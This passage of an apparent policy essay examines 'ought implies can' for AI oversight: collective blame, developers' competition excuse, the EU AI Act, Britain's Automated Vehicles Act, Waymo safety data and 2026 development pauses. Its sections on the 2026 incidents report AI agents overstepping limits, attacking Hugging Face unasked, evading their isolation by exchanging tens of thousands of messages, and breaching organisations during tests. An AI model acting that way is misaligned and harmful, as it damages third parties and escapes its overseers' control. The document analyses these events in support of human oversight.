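She can truthfully say she could not stop it. Her duty now is to try to change his mind, to call her manager or anyone else who can use his button, and to reject whatever payments she can from her own desk. If she does all that and the money still goes out, she has nothing to apologise for.

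If both reviewers are unwilling, each can say that pressing would have been useless because the other would not have joined in. Lawford-Smith thinks that people who agree in advance that none of them will do their part are to blame for the agreement, but not for failing to act once they know that acting would be futile. Even without an agreement, and even though one reviewer's help would not have been enough, it seems fair to blame two unwilling reviewers because neither was prepared to press if the other did.

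Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when a faulty calendar shows each reviewer that the other is on holiday and both reasonably do nothing. According to Lawford-Smith, a group can be blameworthy for failing in its duty even when none of its members is. Whether that is true of the bank may depend on who was supposed to maintain the calendar.

### AI developers and the competition excuse

AI developers who say they can't slow down alone make a similar excuse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it expects its models to have, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

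In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling its pace. One signatory, John Schulman, hoped the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That aim is sensible on Pinkert's account, because people often can't act together until each knows what the others think.

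Anthropic's chief executive followed in September with a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Within hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

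They have found it harder to turn this into an agreement. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to regular meetings about safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that Amodei thought the companies might breach antitrust law by coordinating, and wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver. Four of the companies have already been sued for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

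On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that would require risk assessments and audits, and limit how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). They also wanted the industry to agree on common rules so that careful companies wouldn't lose to reckless ones, but UA.News adds that they did not say what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed that the industry needs to slow down.

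### What does "we cannot do it alone" excuse?

A company that says "We cannot do it alone" may mean that it can't slow its own work or that it can't slow the whole industry. The first claim is false. Huamani and Chan point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the leading developers could in theory slow their models' progress at any time, and Anthropic has since delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals. Slowing down may be expensive, but losing revenue is far less serious than the execution Lawford-Smith's soldiers faced.

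No company can make all the others slow down, so no company has a duty to hold back the whole industry alone, and none is to blame for what its rivals build.

The excuse doesn't cover harm from a company's own systems. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI didn't need its rivals' agreement to contain its own agents. In this respect, a developer is more like a polluter at the lake than a reviewer with half a stop button.

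It is less clear whether a company ought to slow down alone to reduce the risks of the race as a whole. Lawford-Smith distinguishes cases in which every contribution helps a little from those in which nothing improves unless everyone contributes. If each company that slows down makes the world slightly safer, each ought to do so whatever the others do. If slowing down helps only when all of them do it, a company that reasonably believes another won't do it need not slow down.

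Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development would be undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Slowing down might therefore do harm if too few take part. That would be a reason for a company not to stop alone, but it doesn't show that the company is unable to stop, so "ought implies can" doesn't support the argument. To defend continuing on these grounds, the company needs evidence about what its rivals would do and whether it uses its lead to make AI safer.

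Each AI company cites competitive pressure that it helps to create, so it should also consider its own effect on the race. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, and he admits that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, which also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby induces others to race towards superintelligence too.

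### The duties that remain

A company that can't slow the industry alone, like the reviewer whose colleague won't press, still has a duty to try to persuade the others to join it. Van de Poel and Sand similarly argue that although no individual can stop climate change, individuals have a duty to see to it that collective agreements are reached. For an AI developer, this means proposing terms and attending the meetings that the White House accord provides for. If antitrust law prevents an agreement, the company should ask for an exemption or a law instead of treating the obstacle as a reason to carry on. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

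It also has a duty to disclose what it is doing, because its rivals can't reasonably rely on it if they can't check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its recent delay, since the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Embedded evaluators could help if they are free to publish what they find. A company can let them in on its own, so competition doesn't excuse refusing them.

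A duty to support common rules also follows, at least for companies that say they would slow down if others had to. Such rules can protect a careful company from losing to a reckless one. Critics suspect large developers of wanting regulation that keeps out smaller competitors. That suspicion is a reason to examine each rule, including whether it would burden the companies that support it, but it doesn't justify a company in opposing every rule and then complaining that nobody else will slow down.

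A promise to slow down only if every rival does is a weak substitute for these duties. In June, Tech Trenches called an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind one "that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. To make such a promise credible, a company would have to name the rivals that matter, specify what they must do and say who will check. It would then have to work to get those rivals to do it, just as a reviewer who says "I'll press if you do" ought to call the other reviewer.

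Employees and governments have duties as well. Schwenkenbecher argues in *Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations* that groups of individuals can sometimes step in where states fall short. The employees who signed the letter couldn't slow the industry, but they could ask for the means to do so, and more than a thousand asking together were harder to ignore than one. The US government has the least excuse for not acting, because it can change the antitrust rules and bind every developer in the country at once. It can't bind developers in China, but it can negotiate with the Chinese government, which can.

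## How do laws match oversight duties to human capacity?

Governments can bind every company at once, so they can decide who has to oversee an automated system and what help that person must get. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make oversight possible. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead lets some people stop watching the road and makes a company responsible for how their car drives.

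### What must a provider make possible?

The AI Act's main oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In particular, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
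- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

An overseer who can do all this has the knowledge and the power to act that Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight. They also require self-control, but the list doesn't cover how many decisions she faces in an hour or how long she has been working.

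The provider's duty is mostly an obligation of result, because a provider that tries hard but builds a system nobody can oversee has breached it. The provider must build a system that people can oversee, but doesn't have to guarantee that the system never does harm. Read literally, the Act bars any high-risk system that nobody can oversee effectively from the EU market. However, it doesn't define "effectively", and providers must enable the five things on the list only "as appropriate and proportionate".

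Article 14 may also fit AI agents badly. Baum and colleagues point out that human oversight was designed for systems with identifiable moments when a person can intervene, whereas an agent takes a stream of small steps. They think setting an agent's limits in advance is arguably compatible with Article 14.

### What must a deployer provide?

The invented bank's agents would probably not count as high-risk, since the Act does not list paying invoices as a high-risk use. If the bank also let them decide who gets a loan, it would be the deployer of a high-risk system, and the reviewer would be the system's overseer.

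*Article 26* requires the bank to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is also an obligation of result, and it is fair because a bank that can't train one person can choose another. "Support" may be the most important word for the reviewer. If she receives 100 decisions an hour and can properly check only 12, she seems to lack the necessary support, but the Act doesn't specify how much is enough.

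The bank must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must promptly inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend use. A deployer can fulfil this duty without understanding the system's reasoning, because it only has to switch the system off. But the duty arises only once the bank has a reason for concern, and a bank that never tests its reviewers may never discover one. This is more likely because, under a special rule, financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law. Those rules therefore largely determine how closely the bank has to watch its agents.

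Neither article gives the overseer herself a duty. The AI Act therefore doesn't require the reviewer to catch every bad decision, but it doesn't stop the bank from requiring this in her contract or from blaming her when she misses one.

### A weaker duty to teach people about AI

Article 4, on "AI literacy", covers all AI systems, including the bank's payment agents. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, and added that companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

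The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls the new duty an obligation of means. The old duty was already close to one, so the change is smaller than it may seem. Not demanding a guarantee is reasonable, since no employer can make someone learn. But the main reasons lawmakers gave were that strict duties didn't suit every company and burdened small firms, not that companies were unable to meet them.

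Companies still have a reason to take the duty seriously. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that they don't need certificates or standardised courses, but that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

Articles 4 and 26 complement each other well. A company doesn't have to guarantee that all its staff become competent, but it must not assign an incompetent person to oversee a high-risk system.

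| Duty in the AI Act | Who owes it | Means or result? | The ability to oversee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a system that people can oversee (Article 14) | Provider | Result, within what is "appropriate and proportionate" | The provider must create it |
| Assign competent people with authority and support (Article 26) | Deployer | Result | The deployer must find or create it |
| Monitor the system (Article 26) | Deployer | Means | The Act presumes it |
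| Suspend use when there is reason to suspect a risk (Article 26) | Deployer | Result | The deployer needs only the ability to stop |
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Provider and deployer | Means | Both must encourage it but need not guarantee it |

For now, only Article 4 applies. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and lawmakers fast-tracked the Omnibus to postpone them before then. It came into force on 27 July. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as lending, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the bank has to help the reviewer learn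 about AI, but the Act doesn't require it to give her a working stop button or the authority to press it.

### Does a deployer have to use an overseer at all?

According to In Principle's legal analysis *Human oversight of AI systems*, no provision of the Act expressly requires deployers to have their systems overseen. Providers must make oversight possible, and deployers must assign it to suitable people, but a deployer could argue that the deployer's duty applies only if it decides to have an overseer. The Act also doesn't require a system to stop working when nobody is supervising it.

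*In Principle* rejects the reading that the Act makes oversight optional. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. Some deployers must also assess how their system affects fundamental rights and describe how they oversee it, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. The Act's preamble presents human oversight as necessary for safety.

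This interpretation is more convincing, since otherwise providers would have to build stop buttons even if no one had to be there to use them. But the Act doesn't settle the question, and this interpretation relies heavily on the provider's instructions. If those instructions leave out oversight, the deployer's duty rests mostly on the wording about suitable people.

### Is it enough to know about automation bias?

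The Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the causes of this bias include the system's design and the context in which people use it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that a focus on providers doesn't adequately address these causes, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce.

The software company can display a warning about automation bias, but it can't stop the bank from giving the reviewer 36 seconds for each decision. Article 26, which sets the bank's duties, doesn't mention automation bias. A regulator could close part of this gap by treating a manageable workload as part of the "necessary support".

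Awareness probably doesn't help much either. Dissanayake and colleagues warned their programmers that code could pass the automatic checks and still be wrong, yet the programmers missed most of the silent defects. A provider might be able to satisfy the awareness duty with a paragraph in a manual, but regulators would learn more from tests with planted errors.

### Can the overseer do more than say no?

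Lawyers often use "human in the loop" to describe very different jobs. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from the theory of computation to classify these jobs by how much the person can change the result. Let x be a request, t(x) what the machine turns it into, and f the person's decision.

Trivial monitoring: the result is t(x), or nothing if the person stops the machine.

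Endpoint action: the result is f(t(x)), because the machine prepares the options and the person makes the final choice.

Involved interaction: the person and the machine take turns, with no fixed limit on how often the person contributes.

The paper's example is a route planner. A driver who can only accept or ignore one suggested route is a trivial monitor. If the planner offers several routes, her choice of one is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, she tells the planner that she wants to visit her sister, and it asks when she is travelling and what she needs to bring. It may then suggest the train.

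The bank reviewer is a trivial monitor of each payment, because she can approve or reject it but not change it. She still matters, because stopping a harmful payment may protect someone's savings. But having only those two options limits what she can be responsible for. If an agent proposes a bad repayment plan for a customer in debt, she can block it but can't offer him a better one.

Chiodo and colleagues think that EU and UK law overlooks such differences and should assign responsibility according to the arrangement, so that people don't become scapegoats for failures outside their control. The arrangement matters under Article 14 because a trivial monitor can press "stop", but it is unclear whether someone who can only reject an output can "override" it.

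They also believe there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining what a person and a machine did together and assigning responsibility for it. They link this to a trade-off in their model between how much the person can contribute and how predictable the result is, since each contribution she makes opens up more possible outcomes. This link equates predicting what a system will do with explaining what it did, which seems hasty. Nobody can predict a game of chess, but the score sheet shows who made each move. A good log could likewise show what the reviewer did, although it might still be hard to decide which of several contributions caused the harm.

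### The driver who doesn't have to watch

Great Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines self-driving more strictly. A car passes the "self-driving test" only if it can travel safely and legally, in specified places and conditions, without anyone monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately. The principles for judging safety must aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

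A car that needs constant supervision therefore doesn't count as self-driving. The Uber car in Tempe would not have counted, because Uber relied on its driver to watch the road.

Some cars that pass will still need a person who can take over, whom the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the "user-in-charge". This person sits in the car and could control it, but isn't controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. Under Part 2 of the Act, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives during that time, even if it runs a red light while they are reading a novel.

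Removing the duty to monitor the car is sensible because people are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail. But the Act removes it only for cars that can drive without being monitored. People who use driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot still have to watch the road for hours while the car does most of the driving.

The user-in-charge keeps some duties that he is able to fulfil. His immunity doesn't cover his condition or qualifications, so he can still commit an offence by being drunk or having no licence. In effect, he has a secondary duty to stay able to drive. He also loses the immunity if he deliberately tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

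Under the Act, a user keeps his immunity even if the government withdraws the car's authorisation, as long as he couldn't reasonably be expected to know about the withdrawal.

### How long does he have to take over?

A car may issue a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. The government must design its requirements to secure, as far as it considers reasonably practicable, that:

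- anyone who could legally be in charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
- the period is long enough for the user to prepare and take control
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
- the car alerts him again when the period ends
- the car deals safely with the situation if he still hasn't responded.

The Act doesn't fix the length of the period. If it were ten seconds, some people would run out of time, since takeover times in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator ran to about 26 seconds. The Act reduces the danger by requiring the car to respond safely, but the driver's immunity normally ends with the period, so a slow driver might be liable if the car stops somewhere it shouldn't. He stays immune only if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with his lack of response.

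A driver who takes over in time also has some protection. Suppose the car hands him control as it approaches a junction too fast, and he brakes at once but still crosses the line. He is not guilty if the offence results from what the car did earlier and he drove as well as a careful and competent driver could be expected to "in the circumstances".

A defendant has to prove that he was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period hadn't ended. He can hardly do that without the car's data, so his immunity largely depends on getting it. If he claims that the car didn't respond safely, he only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

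### Who takes on the driver's responsibility?

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, that has general responsibility for ensuring the car continues to pass the self-driving test. This is close to an obligation of result, but the required result is an acceptable standard of safety rather than a complete absence of crashes.

The government must aim to ensure that the company has a good reputation, sound finances and the ability to carry out its duties competently. This applies "ought implies can", because someone has to check that the company can do the job before giving it the job. The bank gave its reviewer the job without first checking that the reviewer could do it.

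If the car commits a traffic offence, the government may restrict, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. According to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, companies can also be fined or ordered to put things right, and they can be criminally liable if false safety information leads to death or serious injury. People hurt by the car don't have to wait for any of this, because a separate 2018 law makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself.

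Cars that travel without a user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator, as SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Its employees could then face the same predicament as the reviewer. If one employee has to watch 50 taxis, the law has moved the impossible task from the passenger to the employee, unless the licensing rules limit how many cars each person oversees or require the company to automate more of the work.

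### Could a similar law help the reviewer?

A law on the British model would let the bank's agents make payments on their own only where a regulator had found them at least as safe as a careful clerk. For other payments, an agent would have to ask the reviewer, give her enough time to check, and hold the payment if she didn't answer. She would not be liable for payments nobody had asked her to examine.

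The time limit would have to work differently, however, because a user-in-charge responds to one car, while the reviewer may receive requests from 50 agents. Five minutes is enough for one request but not for twelve that arrive together, so the limit for each request should start only when she is free to look at it. It would also be harder to decide when an agent is safe enough to work alone, because the agent, unlike a car at a junction, faces fraudsters who study the bank's defences and change their methods.

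The immunity would also need to be broader. The British Act protects the user-in-charge from criminal conviction, but the reviewer is more likely to lose her job than to go to prison. She would need a rule barring her employer from punishing her for harm she had no fair chance to prevent.

### What have courts and regulators not decided?

No court has decided whether a deployer breached Article 26 or a provider breached Article 14, because neither article applies yet. So nobody knows how much time counts as "necessary support", whether a warning is enough to make overseers aware of automation bias, or whether limits set in advance count as effective oversight. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to write guidelines on both articles. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published its own *Human oversight guideline*, but courts don't have to follow it.

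The British rules are not in force either. The official text marks the sections on authorisation and immunity as "prospective", and in June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. It can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved the safety principles. It also has to decide how much time a driver gets to take over, and how many driverless cars one person may oversee.

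## Is it wrong to deploy a system that nobody can oversee?

Under Britain's law, a car can't count as self-driving if someone has to watch it constantly. No comparable law stops the invented bank from running 50 agents that its reviewer can't keep up with. But its directors may have a moral duty not to run them:

1. It is wrong to deploy a system that puts other people at serious risk unless someone can guard against the harm.
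2. The agents put customers at serious risk, and nobody can guard against the harm.
3. So it is wrong to deploy the agents.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The evidence on monitoring supports the second premise. The first is harder to defend than its common-sense appeal suggests.

### Refraining is something the bank can do

The directors might reply that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If nobody can protect customers from the agents, then nobody has a duty to, and nobody does anything wrong.

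This reply confuses a duty to guard customers with a duty not to run the agents unguarded. Let D mean that the bank deploys the agents, and G that someone guards against the harm. The first premise gives the bank this duty:

O(not D, or G)

The bank can fulfil the duty in either of two ways. Even if G is impossible, it can choose not to deploy, so the duty is consistent with "ought implies can". The principle excuses the reviewer, because they can't check 100 payments an hour, but it doesn't excuse the directors, because they can switch the agents off.

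A driver who knows he is too tired to drive safely is in the same position as the directors. Once he is on the motorway, he may be unable to stay alert. But he could have stayed at home, and he can still pull over. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks similarly argue that people who do harm while drunk had indirect control while they were sober.

The comparison with a tired driver has two limits. First, the driver may be right to set off if his passenger is bleeding badly and no ambulance can come, so the harm of not driving matters. Second, the driver is dangerous because nobody else is steering, but an AI system might work well with nobody watching it.

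### Sparrow's argument about weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) gave an early and influential version of the argument. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asked whom we should try for the war crime.

The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, they can't predict or control its choices. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The officer who sent the weapon into battle accepted a risk, as he would with artillery shells that may land off target. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold him responsible for its choices. Sparrow thinks the machine can't be responsible either, because punishing it would require it to suffer.

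He also thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Armies owe their enemies at least that much respect, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expected armies to drop that requirement. Battles are getting faster, enemies can jam the link between the weapon and its overseer, and once one country removes the overseer, the others have a strong incentive to follow.

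Unlike the bank's, Sparrow's first premise is about who can answer for a death, not who can prevent it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that there is no gap in responsibility, because either the death was an accident or someone is to blame for an earlier decision.

This reply seems right. An officer controls whether to send an unpredictable weapon into a crowded city, even though he doesn't control which people it kills. If sending it was wrong because of the danger, he is to blame for sending it, and he is the responsible person Sparrow was looking for. The danger then makes the deployment wrong, so the argument no longer needs a premise about blame.

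In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) object that keeping a machine's risk low doesn't turn its wrongs into accidents. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than his colleagues gets no "moral discount" when he does something wrong. That is true of employees, but they can understand that they are doing wrong, and the weapon presumably can't.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke try to solve this by arguing that a machine has no right to act freely, so it can act only on a right that its user lends it, and the user is responsible for what it does. This identifies someone to blame, but it doesn't help that person prevent the harm. The bank could name a director as the user of all 50 agents without making its customers any safer.

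### Who has to prove that oversight works?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, would require the bank to show that its reviewer can cope, even if nobody has proved that the reviewer can't. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably. He thinks such policies make things worse, because a human in the loop gives agencies a false sense of security and lets them shift blame onto junior staff.

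Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. If the agency relies on human oversight, it would need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. Researchers would test the arrangement first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule requiring city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

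This proposal makes the second premise easier to establish. Critics of the bank only have to point out that it hasn't shown that somebody can guard against the harm, instead of proving that nobody can. But the first premise becomes more demanding, because it now forbids deployment without evidence. That seems fair when one party chooses the risk and others bear it. A drug company, for example, has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it.

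Green would let an algorithm make a decision largely on its own if the decision follows clear rules and rigorous tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. But he thinks police shouldn't use facial recognition at all, because the use itself is unjust and better oversight would only make it look respectable.

Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI agents. Their anticipatory oversight depends on software that can represent an agent's limits as reasons, show clearly how the agent followed them, and apply revisions quickly. If oversight of high-risk agents requires such software and nobody can yet build it, they think deployment is impermissible until somebody can. They reject lowering the standard to suit the software. They leave open whether such a deployment would also break Article 14 of the AI Act,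 because the Act ties the oversight it requires to each system's risks, autonomy and context.

Deferring deployment is easier to accept than a permanent ban, and it gives companies a reason to build systems that people can oversee. It also gives them a reason to claim success too early, so someone else should check their claims.

### Should people commit to leaving the AI alone?

Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. In a talk, *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) concluded that some people should stop checking. He argued that people who use AI advice mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the advice just when they would benefit most from it. He thinks decision makers who know their limitations should commit in advance to defer to the AI, much as Odysseus had himself tied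 to the mast because he knew he couldn't resist the Sirens. He also thinks others may make that commitment for them if they don't.

This contradicts the first premise. If a person's interventions make the results worse, the system is safer to deploy without her.

When that happens depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the overseer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she spoils. She reduces the number of errors only if:

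e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and the overseer corrects half of its errors and spoils only 2% of its correct outputs. In every 100 cases, she removes one error and adds about two, so the error rate rises from 2% to about 3%.

But some errors are worse than others. When the bank's reviewer wrongly holds a payment, the delay costs €30, while stopping a fraudulent invoice may save €20,000. With the same numbers, she would save €20,000 in every 100 payments at a cost of about €60, even though she makes more mistakes than she corrects. Himmelreich's argument is therefore more persuasive for a doctor choosing between two diagnoses, where both mistakes could be equally serious, than for someone who can only pause a payment.

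Committing to defer to an AI also requires good evidence, collected beforehand, that it does better alone. Someone has to notice if that stops being true, for example because fraudsters have changed their methods, and be able to intervene.

### Are driverless cars safer than drivers?

The best evidence that a system can be safer without a person in control comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, July 2026) reports that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile.

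A simple count of crashes would have been unfair to Waymo, because people don't report every scrape to the police, while companies had to report even minor ones to the federal government. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the researchers therefore examined 736 reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, and kept only the crashes they judged a human driver would probably have reported. That left 89 Waymo crashes, including 64 with no human driver, over about 50 million driverless miles. Other companies didn't provide their mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate a meaningful rate for them.

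TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common for Waymo. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The study's weak point is the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. But even if they had wrongly left out as many crashes as they counted, Waymo's crash rate would still have been 37% lower than the human rate. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance.

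Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. They cover 271 million driverless miles in five areas up to the end of June 2026. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo claims 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. In Waymo's published data, the rate of these more serious crashes is 0.01 per million miles for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

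Critics quoted by Infobae don't dispute that the cars crash less, but question what this proves. Some say the study compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so it may mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that overall statistics can serve as publicity and distract from unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, thinks current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

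The figures are also weak evidence about deaths. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. An average from past years also can't show what would happen if a faulty software update reached all of Waymo's nearly 4,000 cars on the same morning. The cars could all start making the same mistake at once, which human drivers don't do.

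Despite these limits, the evidence is good enough to show that a car with nobody behind the wheel can be at least as safe as an ordinary driver on the roads where Waymo operates.

### What counts as guarding against harm?

The word "guard" in the argument against deployment is ambiguous, as driverless cars show. It could mean that a person watches the system and intervenes, or that someone keeps the risk acceptably low by any method.

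If overseeing a system means watching it and intervening, the second premise is often true, but Waymo's driverless cars are a counterexample to the first. If it means keeping the risk low by any means, the first premise is plausible, but the second is harder to prove. Waymo guards against harm by testing its cars, restricting where they drive and withdrawing them when it finds a problem. In May 2026, it paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how the cars deal with construction sites, according to *Data*, an Arizona news report on Waymo's safety figures.

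The argument works only if "guard" means the same thing in both premises. Critics of the bank should use the broader meaning, because it makes the first premise more plausible. They then have to show that nobody can keep the risk acceptable by checking payments, capping them, delaying them or limiting what the agents can do. That is easy to show for a bank that has none of these safeguards and relies on one overwhelmed reviewer.

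Some decisions may need a person for reasons other than safety. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if experts agree that the AI is right. This is plausible for a judge who sends someone to prison. But a judge who signs whatever the system recommends hardly owns the decision, so courts can't meet the requirement by adding an overwhelmed overseer. The argument also gives the bank no reason to have a person approve a €40 refund.

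### What does it cost not to deploy?

Refusing to deploy a system can also lead to deaths. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about one crash with serious or fatal injuries every eight days, and about 13 crashes with any injury every week. If so, some people in a city that keeps the cars out will suffer injuries that the cars would have prevented. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept how many people human drivers kill.

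This reply also denies the first premise, at least as a rule without exceptions. Suppose an AI system could diagnose a fatal infection in a village with no doctor. It sometimes makes mistakes that nobody there could recognise, but it saves far more people than it harms. It would be odd to let everyone with the infection die because nobody could oversee the system.

However, a system should be compared with the best alternative, which may not be the present situation. Green notes that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways. A city could reduce deaths with lower speed limits or better buses, though it could allow driverless cars as well. At the bank, the alternative to 50 agents is six agents, or clerks. Suppliers might wait longer for their money and the bank would earn less, but nobody would die. The harm of refraining is therefore a strong reason to deploy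 some systems, but a weak reason to deploy the bank's.

Who benefits matters too. The villagers who face the risk also face the disease, but the bank keeps most of the savings while its customers face the risk of fraud.

### The pauses of 2026

AI developers faced this decision in the summer of 2026, when their systems caused harm before release. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity exercise broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

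METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody could have followed that exchange as it happened. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week after the attack ended.

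On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and news reports. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and rewarding success.

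| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The pause lasted two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: external cybersecurity tests, and reinforcement learning in higher-risk settings | The training pause lasted several weeks |
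| Announced by 25 September | OpenAI: all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards |

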